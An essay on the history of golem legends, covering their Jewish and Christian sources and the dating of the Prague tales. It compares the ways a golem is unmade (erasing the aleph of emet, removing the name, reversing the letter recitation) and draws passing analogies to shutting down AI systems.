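# Turning emet into met: how golem tales imagine switching off, and the hazards of shutdown

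## The golem and the texts that tell of it

In Jewish tradition, a golem is a human figure made of earth and brought to life through Hebrew letters or a name of God. In most of the tales it cannot speak and obeys its maker, and from the seventeenth century on it usually does housework. The letters that give it life can also end it. In the best-known version, the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", is written on its forehead, and the maker rubs out the first letter to leave *met*, "dead", and the figure falls back into clay. Tales of golems that grow too strong or run wild have made the figure a common comparison for machines that people build and may fail to control, first robots, then computers, and now artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these tales are also about stopping, because their plots depend on how a maker undoes his own work.

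The word "golem" is older than the tales. It occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where the speaker says God's eyes saw "my golem", which translators render as "embryo" or "shapeless mass". Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, his introduction to an exhibition at the city's Jewish Museum, reads the verse beside Genesis 2:7, in which God forms Adam from dust and then breathes life into him. The psalm leaves open how the breath enters the body. In a short passage of the Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of rabbinic law and legend, a rabbi makes a man who cannot talk (Sanhedrin 65b). Schäfer takes this as the sign that the man lacks the breath of life. The passage does not call him a golem. According to Gelbin's *The Golem* (2021), people first used the word for an artificial man of clay in the German-speaking lands in the Middle Ages.

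In the first chapter of Genesis, God creates by speaking. God says "Let there be light", and there is light. *Sefer Yetzirah*, the "Book of Creation", an anonymous Hebrew work of disputed date, develops this idea into an account of how the world was built. It derives everything that exists from thirty-two elements: the numbers one to ten and the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. On this view, God made the world by combining letters, so letters are the material of things as well as a way to name them. Schäfer explains in *Golem Variations* that the four letters of God's own name, YHWH, are the most potent. Anyone who knew the right combinations could in principle create things too.

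The twenty-two Hebrew letters form 231 different pairs, and longer sequences add many more combinations, so a would-be maker needed lists. Jewish pietists in the Rhineland, the Hasidim of Ashkenaz (the medieval Hebrew name for Germany), drew them up in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. One of them, Eleazar of Worms, left the earliest known written instructions. The pietists shaped a figure from unworked soil and recited the permutations over it. Their golem did no work, unlike the servant in later texts who fetches water and chops wood. Schäfer describes the making as a ritual that only demonstrated creative power, after which the makers recited the letters backwards and the figure returned to the earth.

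The play on *emet* depends on Hebrew spelling. The word has three letters, aleph, mem and tav (אמת, reading from right to left). Hebrew is usually written without most of its vowels, so erasing the aleph leaves two letters (מת) that already spell *met*. English versions of the tales also use *emeth* and *meth*, or *emes* and *meis*, which reflect different pronunciations of the same letters.

### The texts and their dates

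| Date | Text | Place or language | Kind of witness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late antiquity | Babylonian Talmud, Sanhedrin 65b | Babylonia | Brief rabbinic legend |
| 12th–13th century | Writings of the Hasidim of Ashkenaz | Rhineland | Instructions for a ritual |
| 1674 | Christoph Arnold, letter in a book by J. C. Wagenseil | Altdorf | Christian report, at second hand, about Polish Jews |
| 1714 | Johann Jakob Schudt, *Jüdische Merckwürdigkeiten* | Frankfurt | Hostile Christian compilation from earlier Christian writers |
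| 1748 and later | Jacob Emden, in several works | Altona | Jewish family tradition |
| 1808 | Jacob Grimm, in *Zeitung für Einsiedler* | Heidelberg | Folklorist's republication of Arnold's tale |
| 1834 | Joseph Seligmann Kohn, *Der jüdische Gil Blas* | German | Footnote in a comic novel |
| 1836 | Notice in an Austrian periodical | German | Short report of a local legend |
| 1837 | Berthold Auerbach, *Spinoza* | Stuttgart | Episode in a novel |
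| 1841 | Gustav Philippson, "Der Golem" | German | Ballad in a Jewish newspaper |
| 1841 | Franz Klutschak, "Der Golam des Rabbi Löw" | German | Magazine story |
| 1845 | Meïr Aron Goldschmidt, *A Jew* | Danish | Tale within a novel |
| 1847 | Leopold Weisel, in the anthology *Sippurim* | Prague | Literary folk tale |
| 1909 | Yudl Rosenberg, *Niflaot Maharal* | Piotrków | Modern fiction in the guise of an old manuscript |
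| 1920 | Chajim Bloch, legends of the Prague golem | German | Fiction, plagiarised from Rosenberg |

Sources disagree on a few of these dates. JTA's *In Search of the Golem* dates Klutschak's story to 1838, but the historian Shnayer Leiman dates it to 1841. Leiman's evidence is better because he cites the magazine's volume (8) and page, in a footnote reproduced in On the Main Line's *An earlier written source for the Golem of the Maharal from 1836* (2009). Gelbin dates Weisel's version to 1846, while Dekel and Gurley's *How the Golem Came to Prague* (2013), which specifically traces the order of the Prague versions, gives 1847. Sources give even more dates for Rosenberg's book. Gelbin has 1908, Posen Library's *Yudl Rosenberg* has 1904 for the Hebrew text and 1909 for a Yiddish reworking, and Leiman cites the Hebrew edition as Piotrków, 1909.

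Kohn's novel matters most because it is the earliest of the Prague texts. Its modern editor, Wilma Iggers, dated it to 1834 in one place and 1837 in another. On the Main Line's *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011) confirms the earlier date with a review of the novel from 16 September 1834. The reviewer does not mention the golem, so it is just possible that Kohn added it in a later edition. But he does mention a cemetery legend that appears in the same footnote as the golem, so the footnote was probably there from the start.

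The table also makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Schudt worked from earlier Christian writers and Grimm republished Arnold, so the entries for 1674, 1714 and 1808 are close to being one report repeated. Arnold was a German poet passing on what he had heard about Jews in Poland, and he told of a rabbi called Elias. Emden, by contrast, heard the story from his father, and it was about their own ancestor, Elijah of Chelm, a rabbi in eastern Poland who died in 1583. Emden's version also lacks the play on *emet* and *met*, as the historian Hillel Kieval notes in Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem*. This suggests that Emden was not simply copying the Christian accounts.

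Elijah certainly existed. Leiman's *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* places him in 1564 among the rabbis who permitted an *agunah*, a woman still bound to an absent husband, to remarry. Only seventeenth- and eighteenth-century texts connect him with a golem, and the earliest dates from some ninety years after his death. I would be reading Arnold and Emden too generously if I took them as evidence about the sixteenth century.

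 What the two do show is that people were telling the story by the later seventeenth century.

### How Rabbi Loew of Prague came by a golem

Most people who have heard of golems connect them with Judah Loew ben Bezalel, the rabbi of Prague who died in 1609 and whom Jewish writers call the Maharal, a Hebrew acronym for "our teacher Rabbi Loew". He was a major scholar and had an audience with the emperor Rudolph II. No known text from his lifetime or the two centuries after it connects him with a golem.

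Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, notes that Loew's golem is missing from the sources where one might expect to find it. Loew wrote a great deal but never mentions making a golem. His pupil David Gans praised him in a chronicle of 1592 but did not mention one either. The golem is also absent from Loew's epitaph and from the first sustained biography of him, which a rabbinic scholar from Prague published in 1745.

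Silence of this kind is limited evidence, since an author can have many reasons for leaving out a wonder. Writers who discussed golems without naming Loew provide stronger evidence. In 1615 Zalman Zvi Aufhausen answered a convert to Christianity who had accused Jews of making golems by magic. Aufhausen replied that Jews had lost the ability after the time of the Talmud, and that in German lands their golems came from their mothers' bodies. Leiman grants that a man defending his community had a motive to say so, but doubts that he could have said it openly if a golem had walked through Prague a decade or two before. In a sermon of 1780 Yedidiah Weil, a Talmudist and native of Prague, listed famous golems to prove that they had existed close to his own time. He named those of Avigdor Kara of Prague, who died in 1439, and Elijah of Chelm. Saul Berlin's omission of Loew's golem in 1784 is the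 hardest to explain. He knew a tale in which Loew brings Prague Castle down from heaven for a banquet, but his example of a golem involved a different rabbi, Naftoli.

Kohn made the first known link in print between Loew and the golem, 225 years after Loew's death. Kohn was a Jewish writer who later converted to Christianity, and he published *Der jüdische Gil Blas* anonymously. Its narrator is a Talmud student who comes to Prague, and the golem appears in a long footnote on the city's Old New Synagogue. In *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, Dekel and Gurley (2025) trace the earliest known versions of three legends about Loew to this novel: the golem, the ghost whom the rabbi deceives to learn the cause of a children's plague, and his last contest with Death. They also find that the legends, read together, are ambivalent about the rabbi, whereas later books make him a heroic protector.

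It is unclear whether Kohn wrote down a story that people in Prague already told. Leiman thinks the early printed accounts point to an oral tradition going back at least to the second half of the eighteenth century. Gelbin is more sceptical of folk origins in general and stresses how much the modern golem owes to Christian German authors. Kohn presents the golem as local lore about the synagogue's attic, which somewhat favours Leiman's view, although a novelist can invent local lore. If the story was being told in Prague by 1780, it is also odd that Weil, who lived there for many years and was looking for examples, did not use it.

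After 1834, versions of the tale appeared in quick succession. On the Main Line reports a notice of 16 November 1836 in an Austrian journal of history. In *The Accidental Golem Hunters* (Dekel and Gurley, 2017), Dekel recalls stumbling on an untitled notice from the same year in a Viennese literary magazine. The Viennese poet Ludwig August Frankl and the Danish novelist Goldschmidt wrote their own versions in the decade before 1847. Dekel and Gurley describe an overall shift from tales about various rabbis in various towns, to tales with hardly any names or places, such as Grimm's, and then to tales set in Prague. A story with so few names was easy to attach to a famous rabbi. Weisel's version of 1847 then became the standard one for about sixty years, according to *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, the University of Oregon's account of Dekel and Gurley's work.

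Nobody knows for certain why the story became attached to Loew. Many scholars derive it from the golem of Chelm, and Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, thought it very unlikely that the Prague legend arose independently. Leiman raises another possibility, that the tale passed within Prague from Avigdor Kara to Loew. By the end of the eighteenth century few people remembered Kara, while printers were reissuing Loew's works. The tale of the castle offers a precedent, since it was told of another wonder-worker, Adam Baal Shem, before storytellers in Prague gave it to Loew. The two explanations are compatible, but one popular link between Chelm and Prague is mistaken. Several rabbinic authors made Elijah of Chelm a pupil of Loew. Leiman shows that they had confused him with Elijah Loanz of Worms, who did study under Loew and to whom nobody ascribed a golem.

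### Rosenberg's eyewitness

In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published *Niflaot Maharal* ("Wonders of the Maharal"). He presented it as the work of Loew's son-in-law, Isaac Katz, who had supposedly helped make the golem. He claimed to have obtained the manuscript from a royal library in Metz. The book gives exact dates for the golem's creation in 1580 and its destruction in 1590. It also gives the golem a public mission of protecting the Jews of Prague from the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murdered Christians to use their blood in ritual.

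Leiman shows that the supposed eyewitness did not know the Prague of his own day. In the book, Loew debates with a Cardinal Johann Sylvester, but no cardinal of that name seems to have served in Prague or anywhere else. Loew then meets Rudolph II, as king and emperor, in 1573. Maximilian II held both titles then, and a contemporary account dates the real meeting to 1592. A son-in-law of Loew could hardly have made such mistakes. No one has found evidence that Loew ever stopped a blood libel accusation, either. Rosenberg also published other works from the same alleged library, and the Posen Library's account of him describes popular fiction that he presented as rediscovered manuscripts.

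The story of the Prague golem was in print before Rosenberg was born, so he did not invent it, as people sometimes claim. He added the false sixteenth-century pedigree and many of the adventures, and both spread. Someone used his book to forge a letter, dated 1583, in which Loew explains that Heaven told him to make a golem, and a rabbinic journal was still citing that letter as proof in 2009. Bloch plagiarised Rosenberg's stories for his own collection, and Gelbin finds that the plot of Paul Wegener's film *The Golem, How He Came into the World* (1920) largely follows Bloch. Even Schäfer's introduction gives the defence of the Jews as Loew's reason for making his golem. The older Prague golem, however, is a household servant. The early printed versions that Leiman examined never mention the blood libel, and Gurley regards the golem's role as protector of the ghetto as a twentieth-century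 development.

### From golem to computer

In 1965 Scholem spoke at the dedication of a computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, and proposed naming it "Golem No. 1". In a passage that Gelbin quotes, he compared how the golem and the computer were made: the golem came from combinations of twenty-two letters, and the computer from combinations of two digits, 0 and 1. Comparing how people stop them requires some definitions. A pause is a stop after which people intend to run the same system again, and a termination is a stop they intend to be final. A shutdown button is any means people have of stopping an AI system, whether or not it is a physical switch.

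## Three ways of unmaking a golem: erased letter, removed name, reversed recitation

Golem texts describe three main ways of turning a golem back into lifeless earth. Someone can erase the aleph from the word *emet* on its forehead, which requires only being able to reach the inscription. Someone can also remove the *shem*, a written name of God that the maker put on the golem's forehead or in its mouth. Or the makers can recite backwards the letter combinations that brought the golem to life, which requires knowing the whole procedure for making it. In the oldest story, which uses none of these methods, a rabbi tells an artificial man to return to dust.

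### Rabbi Zeira's command

The story takes up a few lines of the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b). Rava, a leading Babylonian rabbi who died in the middle of the fourth century, claims that the righteous could create a world if they wanted to. He creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira talks to the man and gets no reply, so he concludes that the man is artificial and orders him to return to his dust. The passage ends without describing what happened to the man, though later readers assumed that the order worked.

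Zeira also names the man's makers, in an obscure phrase. *Golems, Gender, and Magic*, a collection of sources on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, takes the phrase to mean that one of the sages made him. Fossum (1985), in *The Name of God*, translates it as "You are a creation by the magicians". On either reading, Zeira infers what the man is from his silence, the sign that he lacks the breath of life, before unmaking him. Fossum supports this link between speech and the breath of life with the ancient Aramaic translation of Genesis 2:7, in which Adam becomes "a speaking spirit". In *Golems and God*, Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism, quotes Rabbi Loew of Prague's explanation that Rava could not give the man speech because nobody can make his own equal, and that even God could not create a second God.

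The passage doesn't explain how the command worked, and it includes no inscription or letters for Zeira to reverse. The Talmud mentions *Sefer Yetzirah* only in the next sentence, about two other rabbis who studied it every Sabbath eve, made a calf and ate it. The one clue is a verse from Isaiah that Rava cites, about sins that separate people from God. Fossum infers that Rava made freedom from sin a condition of creating. If so, Zeira's power to unmake the man may also have come from holiness rather than technique. Zeira did not make the man and does not seem to need to know how Rava did it, whereas the later methods mostly depend on that knowledge or on something the maker has written.

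### Jeremiah, Ben Sira and the golem that asked to be unmade

Letters become part of unmaking a golem in a group of medieval legends about the prophet Jeremiah and Ben Sira, the author of a Jewish book of wisdom. The two lived centuries apart, but the storytellers made Ben Sira Jeremiah's son.

One version comes from *Sefer Gematriot*, a book of traditions from the circle of Judah the Pious, a leader of the Hasidim of Ashkenaz. Ben Sira wants to study *Sefer Yetzirah*, but a heavenly voice warns him that he cannot do it alone, so he goes to Jeremiah. After they study for three years, a man comes into being before them with *emet* on his forehead, "as on the forehead of Adam". The man says that when God wanted Adam to die, God erased a letter from *emet* and left *met*. He wants the same for himself, and he asks them never to make another man, so that people will not go astray as they did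 in the generation of Enosh. Then he explains how they can unmake him.

The translations differ on what the golem asks for. In Idel's, he tells the scholars to reverse the letter combinations and erase the aleph. In Sefaria's, he asks only for the reversal, but the scholars also erase the aleph. Either way, they use both methods, and he turns to ashes at once.

Enosh was Adam's grandson, and the reference to him explains what the golem is afraid of. Sefaria attributes one version of the story to the medieval rabbi Asher ben Yehiel. People ask Enosh how God made Adam, so he shapes a clod of earth into a golem and blows into it. The figure comes to life, and the people declare it their god. (In the Hebrew, but not the English translation, a demon enters with the breath.) The worry in the Jeremiah legends is idolatry, not that the golem will break things or hurt anyone. Jeremiah's golem can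 speak, and it sees the consequences of its existence more clearly than the two scholars do. It wants to be unmade, much as some proposed AI systems would aim to be shut down.

The other well-known version is in a commentary on the Tetragrammaton, the four-letter name of God. An anonymous follower of the mystical tradition called Kabbalah wrote the commentary, which Idel dates to the mid-thirteenth century. In this version, the golem's forehead bears three words from Jeremiah 10:10, *YHWH Elohim emet*, usually translated as "the LORD God is truth". The golem arrives holding a knife and scrapes off the aleph itself. Jeremiah tears his clothes and asks why.

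The golem answers with a parable. An architect built houses, cities and squares, and nobody could match his skill. Two men persuaded him to teach them the secrets of his trade. Once they had learned them all, they quarrelled with him, set up on their own and charged less, six groats for what he did for a thaler in Idel's translation. People stopped honouring the architect and took their commissions to his former pupils. God, the golem continues, made human beings in his own image, and now that two of them have made a man as he did, people will say that these two are the only gods in the world.

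Jeremiah asks what they can do about it. The golem tells them to write the alphabets backwards in the earth they have strewn, concentrating on undoing rather than building up. They do so, and it falls to dust and ashes in front of them. Jeremiah concludes that people should study such things to understand God's power but should not practise them.

In this version, the golem scrapes away the aleph and then goes on talking, with *met* on its forehead, through a whole parable and a set of instructions. It crumbles only after the scholars have written the letters backwards. So in one of the two best-known medieval texts about the erased letter, the golem is killed by the reversal rather than the erasure.

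Both versions probably go back to an older one. Idel translates a Hebrew text that he dates to between the eighth and eleventh centuries, partly because Judah ben Barzillai of Barcelona copied a large part of it at the beginning of the twelfth. It contains the knife, the three words and a simpler parable, in which people make a skilled builder their king and later desert him for others who have learned his craft. The golem's instruction is only "Turn backward". The text also retells the Talmud's story, but in this version Zeira becomes Rava's study partner instead of unmaking his creature, and the two of them produce a calf.

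Idel notices an inconsistency in this older text. A heavenly voice tells Abraham how to study *Sefer Yetzirah* properly, with a companion, so that he can create, which means God permits what the golem later forbids. Idel thinks the golem's protest came from a separate source, and he points to the *Nabatean Agriculture*, which Ibn Wahshiyya translated into Arabic in the tenth century. In that book a sorcerer makes a man who cannot speak or think and who survives for a year without eating. The king forbids the sorcerer to make another, in case it corrupts the faith of the masses. Idel argues that either the Hebrew author knew this story or both authors drew on an earlier one. The two stories are similar, but monotheistic writers often worry about what the masses will worship, so two authors could have reached the theme separately.

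### Truth, death and the seal of God

Scholem read the three words on the forehead as a sentence, "God is truth", which becomes "God is dead" when the aleph is erased, some six centuries before Nietzsche. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin built on this reading to argue that magical creation presupposes the murder of God.

Idel rejects this reading. He takes the words as three names of God, the third being "Truth", so the erasure leaves no statement about God, and it is the golem who dies. His main argument is the parable, in which the architect loses his customers but does not die.

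Whether Scholem's "God is dead" reading holds may depend on the version. It cannot arise in *Sefer Gematriot*, where the forehead carries only *emet*. In the Tetragrammaton commentary, Scholem's case is stronger than Idel allows, because Jeremiah tears his clothes. Jews traditionally did this on hearing blasphemy as well as for a death, and a prophet who had just read "God is dead" would have good reason to do it. The older text that Idel translates does not mention torn clothes. Scholem's reading also doesn't require anyone in the story to believe that God has died, since the golem might be showing its makers what people will think.

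Whichever reading is right, *emet* was a natural word to put on a man, because it could be read as the mark a maker sets on finished work. In the Talmud, truth is the seal of God (Shabbat 55a), and medieval interpreters found that seal in the story of creation. The last letters of three consecutive Hebrew words in Genesis 2:3, where God finishes his work, spell *emet*. The last letters of the words in Genesis 2:7 for God breathing life into Adam spell *hotam*, "seal".

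Shimshon ben Shmuel, whom Idel places in the early fifteenth century, wrote that a golem made from virgin soil and water has vitality, but that we still call it *met* because its maker cannot give it speech or knowledge of God. In his account, God sealed only human beings with *emet*, so the golem counts as dead even while it moves, and there is no aleph to erase.

The claim that Adam too had *emet* on his forehead is harder to trace. Idel knows of no rabbinic source for it. He suspects that it is older than the circle of Judah the Pious, because Ephrem the Syrian, a Christian poet whose work has many Jewish parallels, included a "name" and a crown among the things Adam lost when he sinned. Ephrem's mention of a name is weak evidence for an inscription. Removing the aleph from Adam's own name produces a similar wordplay, turning *adam*, "man", into *dam*, "blood", but the Jeremiah legends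 do not use it.

### Reversing the letters

Reversal makes sense only if the order of letters matters, as it does in *Sefer Yetzirah*. The same three letters spell *oneg*, "delight" (ענג), in one order and *nega*, "plague" (נגע), in another. By the same logic, reversing the sequence that gives a golem life could plausibly take that life away.

The instructions of Eleazar of Worms show how much a reversal had to undo. The makers purify themselves, put on white clothes and work in groups of two or three. They take soil from a mountain where nobody has dug, knead it with running water and shape a body. Then they recite the letter combinations for each limb, using that limb's own letter, and go through the alphabets again with all the vowels and the letters of God's name. According to another collection on Sefaria, one order of recitation produced a male golem and another a female one.

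Scholem described the reversed recitation in an encyclopaedia article that Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem* reproduces. The makers walked around the figure "as in a dance" while reciting letter combinations, and it rose. When they walked the other way and recited the combinations in reverse, it lost its life and "sank or fell".

Other authors imagined the reversal differently. In *Sefer Gematriot* the scholars reverse the combinations, and there is no mention of walking. In the Tetragrammaton commentary they write the letters on the ground and must reverse their intention as well as the alphabet. All of these authors assume that a golem is unmade by reversing the process that made it.

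Simon Magus, a magician in an early Christian text, works on a similar principle without using letters. He boasts that he made a boy by turning air into water, water into blood and blood into flesh, and later turned him back into air. He keeps a picture of the boy in his bedroom as proof. Idel assumes that Simon unmade the boy by running the same changes in reverse, but warns against treating him as a forerunner of the golem makers, since he relies on his own power and on the elements, while they rely on language.

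Reversing the recitation requires makers to remember the procedure well. In the older text that Idel translates, Rava and Zeira study for three years before they can make their calf. When they slaughter it to celebrate, they forget what they have learned and need another three years to recover it. Reversal does not appear in the story, but makers who had forgotten the procedure could not have performed it backwards.

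Mistakes could also injure the person reciting. Abraham Abulafia, a Spanish Kabbalist who died around 1291, taught that each letter governs a part of the body. In a passage on Sefaria, he warns that if a reciter mispronounces a letter, the reciter's own limb governed by that letter will leave its place and change its nature, and the reciter will be maimed.

Abulafia was giving instructions for a mystical exercise, not for unmaking a golem. His warning bears on golems because Idel finds that the techniques for his exercises were identical to those for making them. If a slip in reciting the letters forwards could cripple someone, reciting them in reverse was presumably no safer, since it used the same letters.

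### Did the makers think the golem was real?

The Hasidim of Ashkenaz treated reversal as the last step of the ritual, not as an emergency measure. Bilski (2016) writes in *Jewish Mysticism* that medieval mystics carried it out right after the golem came to life.

In the Jewish Virtual Library article, Scholem argues that golem-making had a purely symbolic meaning for the mystics, as an ecstatic experience that followed a festive rite. He bases this on the elaborate instructions for uttering the letters and on the absence of any practical benefit in the early sources. On his account, the golem became an actual creature with work to do only in later popular legend. Elsewhere he described golem-making as a kind of competition with God's creation of Adam, in which human creative power either emulates God's or opposes it.

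Idel agrees that Abulafia and some of his followers turned the golem into an inner event, in which the mystic meets a double of himself. He also agrees that the early makers had little interest in practical uses. But he disputes that the medieval authors shared one view, and that rivalry with God was at the centre of it.

Idel's best evidence comes from Isaac of Acre, a Kabbalist active around 1300. Isaac held that most people who used *Sefer Yetzirah* could give matter only an animal soul, which is why Rava's man could not speak. He thought Jeremiah and Ben Sira had perfected their souls enough to draw down a speaking, thinking one. Isaac did not doubt that such creation happened, and he left out the golem's warning against it. Idel argues from texts like this that, for some Kabbalists, union with God came first and creation followed from it. A mystic in that state was using divine power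 he had already reached, so he had no reason to see himself as competing with God.

The historian David Shyovitz is closer to Idel on the ritual itself. In *A Remembrance of His Wonders*, he points out that Eleazar set his instructions beside a discussion of the world, the year and the human being as three bodies, all built from the twenty-two letters. Eleazar's golem is then a small world, and the letters are a means of creating a body, not merely of having a mystical experience.

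Shyovitz's point is strong because he draws it from the text that contains the recipe. The soil and water alone would not settle the matter, since symbolic rituals use real materials too. Scholem's reading fits Abulafia well but Isaac of Acre badly, and it cannot explain the Jeremiah legends. If the golem existed only in the minds of two scholars, nobody else could see it, and its fear that the public would worship its makers would make no sense. But the people who performed the rite may have understood it differently from the people who told stories about it.

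### Taking away the name

The practice of removing a written name has a separate history, which began with tales about revived corpses. In the Jewish Virtual Library article, Scholem traces the motif to stories that circulated in Italy from the tenth century. In them, someone revives a corpse by putting a parchment with the name of God in its mouth or on its arm, and the corpse dies again when someone removes the parchment. Later storytellers gave golems the same mechanism. Emden's ancestor takes the name from his golem's forehead, and in the best-known Prague version Rabbi Loew takes it out of his golem's mouth before each Sabbath.

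Writing in the mouth could animate even a severed head. An Aramaic retelling of Genesis on Sefaria explains how the household idols that Rachel stole from her father were made. The makers killed a firstborn man, cut off his head and preserved it with salt and spices. They put a gold plate with incantations under the tongue, and the head talked to them. The retelling doesn't describe anyone removing the plate.

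Fossum collects Jewish traditions in which a written name of God holds the world together. In *Sefer Yetzirah*, God seals the six directions of space with arrangements of his name. In a Talmudic legend, King David digs the foundations of the Temple, and the waters under the earth rise until a potsherd with the name on it forces them back down. The name works for as long as it stays in place, as it does for a golem that lives with a name in its mouth and stops when the name is removed.

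Removing a name also has a legal advantage over erasing it, because Jewish law forbids erasing the name of God. Fossum notes that the rabbis found one exception in scripture. In the ordeal of a wife whose husband suspects her of adultery, the priest writes a curse containing the name and washes it off into water. A maker who takes a slip of parchment from a golem's mouth destroys nothing sacred. If Idel is right that *emet* in the Jeremiah legends is itself a divine name, scraping off its first letter looks much more serious. No text in the group raises this problem, although it would give Jeremiah another reason to tear his clothes.

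At least one tale involves no letters. In 1625 the physician and scholar Joseph Delmedigo reported that Solomon ibn Gabirol, the eleventh-century poet, had made a woman who waited on him. When someone denounced him to the authorities, he proved that she was not a complete creature by taking her apart into the pieces of wood and hinges he had built her from.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Who can use it | Skill | At a distance? | Can the golem live again? |
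| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken command | Rabbi Zeira, who did not make the man | None described; perhaps holiness | Yes, within earshot | Not told |
| Erasing the aleph | Anyone who can reach the forehead, including the golem | Almost none | No | Not told; the body usually crumbles |
| Removing the name | Anyone who can reach the name | Almost none | No | Yes, in the Prague tales |
| Reversing the recitation | People who know how to make a golem, or have a golem to teach them | The whole procedure | No touch needed, but the makers are present | Only by making another |

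The two entries begin with "anyone" because erasing the letter or removing the name doesn't require the golem's maker. In the stories, the maker nearly always does it, but in the Tetragrammaton commentary the golem does it to itself.

Erasing the letter or removing the name is quick, but someone has to get close to the golem, which is a problem if it resists or has grown too tall. Reversing the recitation requires no contact, but it is slow and easy to get wrong, so it suits a golem that stands quietly in the middle of a circle. None of the stories has a maker reversing the alphabet while his golem attacks him. Zeira's command is the only method that is both quick and free of contact, but later storytellers stopped using it.

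Whether a golem can be revived depends on what the unmaking destroys. A removed name stays intact, so the maker can put it back if the body has survived. Reversing the recitation turns the body back into loose earth and leaves nothing to restart. Revival is less certain after the letter is erased, because the maker could in principle write the aleph again, but the golems in these tales tend to fall apart as soon as it is gone.

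### Was the aleph a safety device?

The medieval texts do not support the idea, common in modern retellings, that the aleph is an off switch that a prudent maker builds in from the start. Sefaria's collection reflects the modern view when it calls *emet* and *met* the golem's "activation/de-activation code".

The letter would count as a built-in safety device only if the maker put it there, knew what erasing it does and intended to erase it if something went wrong, and if erasing it worked. The letter in the Tetragrammaton commentary meets none of these conditions. The golem appears with the words already on his forehead, so the scholars did not write them. Jeremiah is appalled when he sees the aleph removed, and he has to ask what to do next. Idel stresses that the golem teaches its makers how to undo it, because they have mastered only how to make it. Removing the letter also doesn't stop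 the golem from talking.

*Sefer Gematriot* comes closer, because in it God had already used the letter to end Adam's life. But the scholars learn this from the golem, and they combine the erasure with a reversal, so the text doesn't show whether erasing the letter would have been enough by itself. Eleazar's pietists knew beforehand how to return a golem to earth. Their method was recitation, and they used it because the ritual was over.

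The safety reading, which treats erasing the letter as an emergency stop, fits the later tales much better. Idel finds that the golem becomes a physical danger to its maker only in stories about historical figures, from the last decades of the sixteenth century onwards. Scholem connects the change with Elijah of Chelm. In the Jewish Virtual Library article, he describes a servant that grows daily until its owner has to erase the aleph to keep it from overpowering the household.

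Even so, the makers in these tales need not have planned for trouble. Writing that keeps a golem alive also gives its maker a way to stop it, whether or not he intended one. The position of the writing also suggests that it was not a deliberate precaution. The forehead suits the seal that God was supposed to have set on Adam, but it is a poor place for an emergency stop because it gets harder to reach as the golem grows.

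## The stop on Sabbath eve in the Prague tales

Jewish law forbids work on the Sabbath, which lasts from Friday evening until nightfall on Saturday, so in the Prague tales Rabbi Loew disables his golem each week before the Sabbath begins. One Friday he forgets, and the golem runs wild. The versions share this outline but differ on what Loew does on an ordinary Friday, how he ends the rampage and whether the golem survives.

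### From a swaying synagogue to wrecked streets

The oldest version is Kohn's footnote of 1834. Loew animates the golem by putting a paper that bears God's name in its mouth. He takes the paper out at night, and he has one paper for weekdays and another for the Sabbath. On the Main Line, paraphrasing the German with some hesitation, takes this to mean that the golem has the Sabbath off like anyone else and need not obey its master. One Friday night Loew forgets to take the paper out. As soon as the congregation sings Psalm 92, which marks the start of the Sabbath, the golem causes such a commotion that the whole building sways. The congregation stops praying, Loew puts in the weekday name, the golem calms down and the service resumes. Kohn adds that Prague still commemorates the event with a fifteen-minute break after the first psalm.

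In this version, Loew makes the golem obedient again rather than unmaking it, and it is still alive when the prayers go on. His remedy is puzzling, because if he had left Friday's paper in the golem's mouth, the weekday name was already there and putting it back should have changed nothing. Perhaps the golem had the Sabbath paper in its mouth, or perhaps Kohn did not work out the details. Either way, Loew ends up with a golem in weekday order on the Sabbath, which the two papers were presumably meant to prevent.

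The next known version is the notice of November 1836, which *Golems, forgeries and images of disrobed women in rabbinic literature* (2010) identifies as Frankl's. Leiman finds it similar to the version Auerbach published a year later, except that it omits the psalm. Frankl's early telling in Posen Library's *Ancestral Tales and Legends* opens with a trunk-like piece of clay under the synagogue roof before turning to the rabbi. Frankl uses the tale to explain an object that people in Prague believed they still had.

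In Auerbach's novel *Spinoza* (1837), an old maidservant, Chaya, tells the story with a simpler weekly routine. The golem is clay from Friday evening to Sunday morning, so it needs no separate Sabbath name. In this version, the forgotten stop explains why Prague sings the Sabbath hymn, Psalm 92, twice.

Kohn and Auerbach agree that something unusual happened around this psalm in Prague, but Kohn describes a break and Auerbach a repetition. A reader's comment at On the Main Line gives a third account, in which only the Old-New Synagogue repeated the psalm. In this version, Loew arrived late because he had been laying the golem to rest for good, and the congregation, which had already said the psalm, said it again when he came. People often invent stories to explain a custom whose origin they have forgotten, and those stories usually differ. The disagreement therefore suggests that the custom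 is older than the stories, although a maidservant in a novel and an anonymous commenter are weak evidence for what Prague congregations did.

The story of the psalm later reached religious readers. Leiman reports that Yitzchok of Skvere, a Hasidic rabbi who died in 1885, retold it, and that it appeared in Yiddish in 1890 and in Hebrew in 1903. A contributor to a rabbinic journal then cited it as proof that Loew had made a golem. The earliest printed versions are all in German, and *Golems, forgeries and images of disrobed women in rabbinic literature* attributes this to the Romantic fashion for collecting folk tales, which Jewish writers shared. Yitzchok may have heard the story by word of mouth or learned it indirectly from Auerbach's novel.

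In Weisel's 1847 version, which Sefaria gives in English, Loew can bring figures of wood as well as clay to life, and his golem sweeps the streets. One Friday he forgets to take the shem from its mouth, and the golem tears down houses, throws rocks, uproots trees and thrashes about in the streets. People hurry to tell the rabbi. The Sabbath and its ban on work have already begun, but the Old-New Synagogue has not yet inaugurated the Sabbath. Loew runs to the golem and tears out the shem, and the clay falls and crumbles. He is so terrified that he no longer wants to make such a dangerous servant.

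Weisel moved the danger from a swaying building into the town, left out the psalm and made the ending permanent. He also describes Loew as a skilled mechanic with an automaton. Gelbin finds an optimistic Enlightenment view of reason and technical progress in Weisel's portrait of Loew, and she points out, correctly, that the rabbi comes to no harm. But the ending is hard to read as optimistic about the machine, because Loew gives up making golems even though he has just shown that he can stop his own.

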